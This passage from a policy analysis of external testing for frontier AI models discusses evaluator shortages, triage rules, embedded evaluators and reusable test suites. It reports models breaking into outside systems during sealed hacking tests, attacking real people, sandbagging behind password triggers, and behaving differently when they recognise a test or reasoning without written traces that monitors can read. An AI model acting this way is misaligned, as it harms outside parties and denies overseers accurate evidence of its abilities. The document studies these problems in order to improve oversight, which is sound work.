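**No evaluator found.** The other exemption, also in Appendix 3.5, applies when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The developer must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, and explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions.

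Some exemption like this is hard to avoid, because without it a shortage of evaluators could block a release that nobody had reason to fear. But as the shortage worsens, more models go untested even when everyone follows the rule. A developer can also influence whether its search succeeds. It must give the evaluators it appoints adequate time and resources, but a call that offers poor pay and awkward dates may attract nobody.

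How often developers can use this exemption will depend on which evaluators count as qualified. The AI Office is working on a system that would score evaluators on their skills and independence, and it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict scoring would keep out weak or dependent evaluators, but it would also shrink the pool, so more developers could truthfully report that they had found no qualified evaluator.

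### The American framework and the bills in Congress

In the United States, the government decides which models are covered, but only after a developer comes forward. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses that process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a ruling on a model still under development. If it is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

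According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, officials showed companies the resulting framework on August 4 and do not plan to publish it. Forlini describes the 30 days as ending at public release. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a covered model is closed-source, shows state-of-the-art abilities and presents a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined the last two criteria. Nolan also reports that developers are to submit a version as close to launch as possible. This lowers the chance that the tested model differs from the released one, but leaves little time to fix problems.

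The American framework gives the government at most 30 days, while the EU's similar figure of 20 business days (four weeks) is close to a minimum.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot releases that Nolan says worry Washington most. Evaluators can still test these models after release, but by then nobody can recall them. A model that is strong in biology but poor at hacking may also be left out, because the order's benchmarks measure only hacking. The unpublished terms may cover such a model under national-security risk.

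Keeping the threshold secret prevents developers from tuning a model to land just below it. But outsiders can't tell whether a model that wasn't reviewed should have been, and smaller laboratories complain that they don't know whether the framework applies to them.

It is unclear how voluntary testing is in practice. In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, and allowed them back after work on their security. Companies may therefore not treat an invitation to submit a model as optional.

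Congress has since moved towards a general requirement to test models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills in early December. Under the MONITOR Act, an advanced model would need approval before release. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before any deployment, internal or external. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and, like the MONITOR Act, relies on independent verification organisations for assessments.

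The SAFE AI Act's trigger would address Hobbhahn's objection that public release is the wrong moment to test, but it would also increase the amount of testing needed. If it added ten unreleased models a year to the hypothetical budget, the number of model-risk pairs would rise from 160 to 200, and the same 75 tests would cover 38% of them.

### Matching depth to the size of the change

Suppose a comparison rule like the EU's exempts 20 of the 40 yearly releases in the invented budget from outside testing for all four risks. The other 20 need 80 deep tests, and the evaluators can do 75. The five missing tests could fall under the exemption for developers that found no evaluator. Without the comparison rule, that exemption would have had to cover 85 pairs of release and risk. But the 20 exempt releases get no outside testing, and total coverage is still 47%.

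Testing models at different depths is an alternative to excusing some of them outright. Small updates get a light test through ordinary access, and big jumps get a long one with deep access, at Charnock and colleagues' Level 2 or above. The Code already applies this principle to developers' own testing. Developers run light tests at trigger points, widen or deepen the assessment if the results call for it, and do the full assessment before release. Limiting deep access to big jumps also helps security, because giving it to outsiders can put a model's weights at risk, and a developer can guard a few such arrangements more easily than forty.

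In the budget, a light test takes 2.4 person-weeks per risk. Testing the 20 excused releases for all four risks therefore takes 192 person-weeks, as much as eight deep tests. That leaves enough capacity for 67 deep tests of the 20 bigger releases. Together, the 80 light tests and 67 deep tests cover 147 of the 160 release-risk pairs, or 92%.

Graded depth improves safety less than it improves coverage. If the rule sorts models well, and the excused pairs each have a 2% chance of hiding a dangerous ability while the rest have a 10% chance, graded depth finds about 5.7 dangerous abilities a year, slightly fewer than the 6 that evaluators would find by ignoring the excused models. If the rule sorts no better than chance, and every pair has a 6% chance, graded depth finds about 4.2, compared with 3.6 if evaluators ignore the excused models. The light tests increase the number of findings only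 when the excused pairs have more than a 4% chance of hiding something. Below that, they protect against a bad rule but reduce findings by about a third of one a year.

The light tests are most useful when outsiders run them. Under the current Code, an exemption rests on the developer's own benchmarks, so a surprising score from an outside test would give the AI Office a reason to reconsider it.

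## How a triage rule can miss a dangerous model

Triage makes sense if a few models pose most of the risk, if easily checked signs can identify those models, and if the testers it frees have more useful work to do.

The risk from dangerous abilities is probably concentrated, since few developers can build a model that is near the best at hacking. Bad tendencies may be spread more evenly. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the test in simulation. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other developers behaved similarly. If every model-risk pair in the invented budget had the same 6% chance of a hidden problem, picking the "riskier" half would be no better than picking half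 at random.

Freed testers are also harder to reassign than the arithmetic implies. A chemist can't take over a hacking test, and a developer that allows three weeks of access may refuse six. Spreading the 75 deep tests evenly puts about half of them on the safer pairs. Moving those to the riskier pairs raises the number of dangerous abilities found from 3.6 to 6 a year, but if half of the moved tests never took place, it would rise only to 4.5.

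Most of the doubt, though, is about the cheap signs.

### A screening example

Suppose 4 of the 40 yearly releases in the invented budget have a dangerous hacking ability. Evaluators give every release a light test for hacking and give a deep test only to the releases that the light test flags. It flags 3 of the 4 dangerous models and wrongly flags 6 of the 36 harmless ones. Nine models get deep tests, and the fourth dangerous model is among the 31 that don't.

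That is a much better light test than the one in the earlier comparison of deep and shallow testing, which caught only 20% of dangerous models. A screen can do better because it only has to raise a suspicion and can afford false alarms. But its catch rate matters a great deal:

| Light test | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Deep tests | Dangerous models excused | Chance that an excused model is dangerous |
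|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 3 in 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3% |
| Test awareness cuts detection to half | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6% |
| Catches 20% | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 10% |

Before any test, each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so in the last row passing the screen means almost nothing.

Forty light tests and nine deep ones take 312 person-weeks, against 960 for testing all 40 models deeply. If the other three risks followed the same pattern, the whole programme would take 1,248 of the 1,800 person-weeks available, leaving enough for 23 more deep tests. The deep tests would also miss some dangerous models. At an 80% catch rate, they would find on average 2.4 of the 3 that the screen had flagged.

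A triage rule for models can fail because of what it leaves out, as one of Anthropic's searches for dangerous behaviour did. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed this could have happened, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then ran a crude scan for signs such as web addresses over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, about 2%. That search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

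### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness means that a model recognises a test as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which kind each was. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest commercial model from each developer did best. The study measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

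In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Evaluators who rely on a model's written reasoning to understand what it was doing therefore have less evidence.

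A model can suspect a test and behave the same anyway, and the evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, against 39% of the others. But the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to carry out a hazardous instruction, and did so. The experiments summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also had mixed results. Adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models in another.

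Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for giving almost no indication of which way the choices moved, or how far, which is the information a triage rule needs.

A model can look safe because it behaves better when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a safety limit of 10%. If recognising the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%. More runs of the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely. To find the gap, evaluators have to compare test-like conditions with realistic ones, which takes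 longer than a light test usually allows.

Making the test realistic includes choosing who appears to be asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes an August 2026 Transluce study that tested Claude with 280 user identities, from ordinary Americans to famous AI researchers. With the famous researchers, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. For one of them, Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points, and Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Of the 24 models that the team compared, 22 were less confident when given her name. The researchers don't consider these shifts obviously harmful so far. But a light test that uses made-up names would miss any behaviour that appears only with the names of real people.

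Recognising a test matters more if the model then sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and inspecting the models' internal calculations. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, they found the missed sandbagger but still got three of the five wrong.

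In the same game, though, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less for triage, because the screen is meant to measure what a model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score. Evaluators would need permission to fine-tune the model, which is part of Charnock and colleagues' Access Level 2 and more than most light tests get. Taylor and colleagues caution that underperformance tied to a password may be easier to undo than a reluctance that a model developed by itself. They also deliberately trained the models to underperform, so the game doesn't show how often commercial models sandbag, and the table's fall in detection from three in four to two in four is only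 an assumption.

A developer could also explain away a bad result by saying the model thought it was being tested. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought none of it was real.

### Dangers the screen doesn't measure

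A training-compute threshold can miss models that improve by other means. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better at many tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. By Epoch's rough figures, a developer that spent $2 million on later training could cut its spending on initial training from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance. A rule that sent only the largest models to evaluators would have favored GPT-4.5 over the more capable GPT-5. Such a rule can also waste testers' time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more initial training than any model before it, but assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller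 rivals.

A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model spends on each answer. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculates from OpenAI's results that giving a model 100 times more compute at use brings the same gain as about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. A customer who pays for long runs could therefore have a much stronger system than the one the rule considered. Light tests have the same problem because they usually cap the compute a model may spend. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The research reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) supports keeping training-compute thresholds as a first filter but never relying on them alone.

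A screen that averages performance across subjects can miss a model that is strong in only one. A model that scores 90% in biology and 40% in nine other subjects averages 45%, below a generalist that scores 60% in everything. Screening each risk separately, as the EU's Code does, solves this for any risk that has a test. A screen can also miss a stronger model if it uses a test that most models already pass. If the reference model scores 95% on a hacking benchmark and a far stronger successor scores 96%, the two will look alike.

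Comparing each update with the last version that outsiders tested stops small score increases from adding up unnoticed, but it doesn't catch changes that the benchmark doesn't measure. For example, a developer might add web access in March, a longer memory in May and permission to run programs in July. Each change might look minor, but together they turn a chatbot into an agent. A simple backstop would be to require an outside test after a fixed number of updates have skipped one, whatever the scores.

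Rules that apply at release also miss models in use inside the company. One of Anthropic's four incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Some developers report on such models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Continuous review of the developer suits these models better, since there is no release to trigger a test.

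### Margins, random checks and outside rulings

Evaluators can widen the safety margin so that the light test flags more models, which would catch a dangerous model that scores just below the line. Under the budget, they could run 14 deep tests for each risk, so they could widen the margin enough to catch the fourth dangerous model if doing so wrongly flagged at most 10 of the 36 harmless ones. But a wider margin won't catch a model that scores far too low because it is sandbagging or because the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

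To help with this, evaluators could deeply test some excused models chosen at random. If the screen catches three in four dangerous abilities, the 23 spare deep tests would cover 19% of the 124 excused model-risk pairs, 4 of which would be dangerous. These tests would find about 0.6 dangerous abilities a year, far fewer than the same number of tests on flagged models. They would be more useful for showing how often the screen misses, which nobody would otherwise learn. If test awareness cut the screen's detection rate to half, evaluators would have 27 spare tests, and the chance of finding at least one missed model in a year would rise from roughly a half to three-quarters. A year without a finding would be weak evidence that the screen works, and several such years would be better evidence.

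Random checks would also discourage developers from biasing comparisons in their own favour, provided that models were selected for checks after developers had filed their comparisons. One drawback is that some developers with harmless models would have to wait weeks for a test. Testing after release would avoid the wait, but a dangerous model would be in use in the meantime.

Chiodo has a different kind of sampling in mind. He told Krywko that auditors need to catch a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that reviewing random interactions is enough, because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is weaker against random deep tests before release, which can probe for abilities that no user has yet drawn out. Chiodo's concern is a stronger objection to those tests, because a model can recognise them too.

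Another safeguard would be a quick outside ruling on each exemption. An official would read the developer's comparison, rerun a few benchmarks and answer within, say, ten working days. If each ruling took one person-week, all 124 would take as much staff time as five deep tests. Rulings would catch a badly chosen reference model, a missing tool or a series of small updates. They would not catch a sandbagging model, because rerunning the developer's benchmarks would produce the same misleading scores.

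If the official missed the deadline and silence counted as approval, models could skip testing because of a shortage of officials, just as they do now because of a shortage of evaluators. If silence blocked the release, harmless models would wait in a queue. A compromise would be to let the release go ahead but give the model a higher chance of being picked for a random check.

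## Reviewing a developer continuously instead of testing each release

Triage rules mostly apply to individual releases, whereas continuous review covers the whole company. Evaluators learn how a developer trains, safeguards and monitors its models, and they keep that knowledge current, so they can treat a new model as a change to something they already understand.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because it can be unsafe even when each part looks fine. A model might pass every hacking test while its developer guards the weights so badly that a thief could copy them. Testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

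Some warning signs also fade before release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under test rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. They warn that scheming can grow during training and then become hidden if the model learns not to write down that part of its reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the released version would find no trace of it.

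### What to check, and how often

Brundage and colleagues sort auditing work by how fast its subject changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors periodically examine them in depth. A model's answers through the API and its safeguard settings can change any day, so software monitors them. The software might send the same few hundred prompts every night and raise an alert when the answers shift, but a person would still have to investigate why. New releases and serious incidents trigger separate reviews.

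It is less obvious how often to check the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues say these systems change continuously, even though they look like slow-moving infrastructure. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI widened its monitoring requirements. An auditor's June description of those requirements would have been out of date by September, in this case because the company had improved.

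Old findings therefore need an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails, which they think can happen within days or weeks of the finding. For example, a finding that a company's monitor would catch an agent copying the model weights might depend on the monitor seeing everything the agents do, no agent being able to switch it off, and agents writing down their reasoning. A new model that reasons well without writing anything down would void the finding, even if nobody had changed the monitor.

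Somebody has to notice that the assumption has failed, and often only people inside the company can. Charnock and colleagues point out that reviews triggered by events depend on the developer reporting the event and on both sides agreeing that it was serious enough. Fixed schedules avoid that problem but give the developer time to tidy up. Nuclear and food inspectors deal with this by making unannounced visits, which are harder to arrange at an AI company because the visitors may need vetting, company laptops and supervision before they can see anything.

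### Evaluators inside the company

One way to review a developer continuously is embedded assessment, which Charnock and colleagues define as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while the evaluators work in its offices. Regulators in other industries have long done this. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

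Continuous review of AI developers began very small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, investigated the Hugging Face incident on site at OpenAI. There were three investigators, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

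That visit was planned for two days but grew to six, because early drafts of the report left questions open and OpenAI agreed to further visits. Even so, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. In a third exercise, which METR reported in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found weaknesses.

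Embedding became stated company policy between the second and third reports. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have desks, company laptops, permissions like those of its own risk teams, and continuing access. Sam Altman then made his promise of employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which committed them to little.

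More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for editorial control, protection from retaliation, several evaluators per company, and the same level of access as highly privileged staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which started in October, is the closest to what the company heads described. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI's arrangements are shorter and narrower:

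- Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months on whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that the access is not comparable to an employee's. A fuller assessment is meant to follow in early 2027.
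- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the programme exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point, since the main readers of that work will be OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo's and Transluce's stays are long but also have end dates, and their findings can become outdated once the evaluators leave.

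### Does it save testers?

Reviewing a developer continuously should save some testing capacity. Evaluators who already know a company's systems don't have to learn them again for the next model, and their contracts, laptops and clearances are in place, so they can start work immediately after an incident. They can also check whether the developer fixed a problem found earlier and whether the fix still works.

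Whether this justifies keeping people on site depends mostly on how much carries over from one model to the next. In the invented budget, each evaluator has 18 weeks of hands-on testing time a year. Suppose a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, spends all of that time, 108 person-weeks, on one company. The first deep test of each risk takes the usual 24 person-weeks. Tests of later models take only 12, because the evaluators already have a working test and know what normal looks like. The table compares this with testing every release separately for all four risks.

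| One developer's year | Separate tests (person-weeks) | Continuous review (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Five releases, all later tests at 12 | 480 | 396 |
| Five releases, half of the later tests back at 24 | 480 | 492 |
| Two releases, later tests at 12 | 192 | 252 |

Continuous review saves 84 person-weeks, or 17%, with a developer that releases many similar models. The saving disappears if half of the later tests have to start afresh, and there is none with a developer that releases two models a year. However, the 108 person-weeks also cover security, monitoring and unreleased models, which separate tests leave out, so continuous review still has some value in the last two rows.

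These figures are invented, and the real carry-over could be higher or lower. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. If it recorded the hours each review took, it could probably estimate the carry-over better than any model can.

The effect on other developers is more worrying. Suppose four large developers make 20 of the year's 40 releases and ten smaller ones make the other 20. Reviewing the large developers continuously takes 1,584 of the 1,800 person-weeks, leaving enough for nine deep tests. Total coverage rises from 47% to 56% of model-risk pairs, but the smaller developers get nine tests for their 80 pairs, or 11%. If half of the later tests had to start afresh, reviewing the large developers would take 1,968 person-weeks, more than the whole field has.

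That may still be a sensible use of people if the four large developers build nearly all the dangerous models, which is more likely for models that are dangerous because of their hacking ability than for those that are dangerous because of bad tendencies.

Staffing is already tight. Six people are about a sixth of METR's August headcount, and METR also has work at OpenAI. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August but has had trouble finding people to hire. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to move staff away from pre-release testing, and hope that demand will enlarge the field over time.

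Because participation is voluntary, embedded evaluators may also end up at the companies that least mind being examined. A company that lets evaluators in takes on risks that its rivals avoid, because the evaluators may find something embarrassing and a court may demand their notes. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

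Company-level review takes fewer resources when the evaluators work from outside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. METR combined the answers with its own tests to judge whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission. This one exercise covered four companies over a set period, regardless of what they released during it. However, METR had to rely on the companies' answers for much that it couldn't see for itself.

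### Keeping a distance

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks become part of the company and find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

This problem is hard to fix because the contact that causes it also makes embedding worthwhile. Chiodo himself says that auditors need people more than documents, and Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Rules about money don't help much, because evaluators who take no payment and own no shares can still like the people they work beside.

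As a safeguard, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who never work on site review the findings from time to time. Rotating staff would also help. If two of a team of six left each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, but a third of the team would always be learning the company's systems, which would reduce the saving that justified the team.

Cooling-off periods limit where people can work next. Some senior US bank examiners may not take paid work for a year from a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want such periods in both directions, so that a developer's former employee couldn't audit it straight away either. Charnock and colleagues worry mainly that an evaluator will carry one developer's secrets to a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. These periods make evaluators harder to find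 in a field already short of people, since many qualified people come from the developers or might want to join one.

Control over publication matters more than any of these, because a developer that can censor an evaluator's report can get the same result as one that has captured the evaluator. Amodei has said that Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact shows that the review isn't independent, and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, as long as it has a limit.

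The terms of a review can greatly affect what the public learns from it, as those at OpenAI show. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't see the findings that outside testing could never supply. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI granted and refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

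Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet acted on. Regular reports make it harder for an evaluator to go quiet, and readers could see a sudden softening in tone. A developer can release four models in seven weeks, so each quarterly report would need to state which versions it covers and what would invalidate its findings. The developer would then publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. Evaluators still on site could check whether it had kept to the plan.

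## Shared and reusable test suites

Much of the saving from continuous review comes from building a test once and reusing it on the same developer's next model. Evaluators could extend that saving across the field by sharing the software that runs their tests, the tasks and environments in their test suites, and their results.

### Software, tasks and results

Testing software is the easiest part of a test suite to share because it stays useful after everyone has seen it. AISI released Inspect, its toolkit for setting up, scoring and logging tests, as open source in May 2024, and more than 240 people have since contributed to it. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own framework because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which covers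 supporting infrastructure, such as systems for containing untrusted code and controlling each team's spending on model calls. Until then, serious evaluation teams had mostly built this infrastructure from scratch.

One danger of a shared test setup is that models may learn to recognise it. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. If dozens of evaluators used the same environment, a model that had learned to recognise it might be able to tell when any of them was testing it.

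A common framework also makes tasks easier to share. Apollo Research wrote in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that moving its tests into partners' frameworks had been "quite painful". In November 2024, AISI launched a companion library, Inspect Evals, with dozens of ready-made tests, including most of those that developers commonly report. It now has more than 200, and its users include METR and the US centre. Its maintainers say in Manifund's *Inspect Evals* that evaluators would otherwise have to run unmaintained research code. Shared tests still need upkeep, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on running the library, leaves several of the difficulties as open questions.

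Sharing results uses the least testing capacity because nobody has to run new tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, reuses records of earlier runs on one of AISI's simulated company networks to study how performance grows with computing power. Sharing results also prevents duplication. If 15 of the 75 tests in the invented budget repeated another evaluator's work, coverage would drop from 47% to 38%. But a shared result may go out of date as soon as the developer updates the model.

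### The arithmetic of reuse

The cost of a reusable test is:

cost per test = (cost of building ÷ number of uses) + cost of each run

In the budget, building a test takes 10 person-weeks, and each run takes 14, including reading the transcripts and writing the report. If evaluators run each test on five models, building takes 2 person-weeks per run instead of 10, and the total per run falls from 24 to 16. The 1,800 person-weeks are then enough for 112 deep tests, or 70% of the 160 model-risk pairs.

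| Uses of each test | Person-weeks per test | Deep tests a year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 75 | 47% |
| 5 | 16 | 112 | 70% |
| 10 | 15 | 120 | 75% |
| Unlimited | 14 | 128 | 80% |

Most of the gain comes from the first five uses. Even if evaluators already had every test they needed, they couldn't cover every pair, because they would still have to run the tests and interpret the results. Automation could reduce that work.

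Computing adds little to these costs, at least for some hacking tests. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long attempt on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with Opus cost about as much as half a day of a technical employee's time, using IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year per employee. Computing costs may become more significant, since Axios reported in July that larger tests were using more and more computing power.

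Reusing tests is worthwhile only if they keep working. If each pair has a 6% chance of a hidden dangerous ability and tests catch 80% of cases, 112 reused tests would find 5.4 cases a year, compared with 3.6 for 75 fresh tests. If repeated use lowered the catch rate to 54%, the 112 tests would find only about as many as the 75 fresh ones.

Hard tests also cost much more to build than budgeted. A person-week of testing in the budget costs about $19,000. Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted $50,000 to $100,000 for one unpublished software flaw, so the twenty flaws for a hard hacking test would cost as much as 51 to 103 person-weeks. Evaluators would have to use that test on roughly 6 to 11 models before its cost per model fell to that of an ordinary test used once. They might not get that many uses, because a flaw stops being secret when the software's maker finds and fixes it.

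Cheaper ways to get hard test items have their own problems. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself, but this would give a model with strong hacking skills access to other people's systems. Irregular, a commercial testing company, has models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. This avoids paying for flaws, but when a model finds nothing, the evaluators may not know whether there was anything to find.

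### What wears a suite out

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it as a standard measure of their models. OpenAI stopped using it eighteen months later because of flawed tests and contamination (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). The company discussed contamination in its own GPT-5.2 as well as in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

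Developers can also raise a score without a leak by training on tasks that resemble the test. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Some of that improvement was probably real skill, and some may have been specific to the benchmarks. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

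Results for GPT-6 Astra give a rough idea of how much an old test can overstate a model's ability. ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on the standard version and 39% on a version dated June to August 2026 (cited in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). Contamination explains at most that 61-point gap, and may explain much less, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

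Even a test that never leaks loses its value once models solve nearly all of it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half had reached this point, with older ones more likely to have done so. Expert-built benchmarks lasted longer, but keeping the test data private, which can protect a suite from contamination, made no difference.

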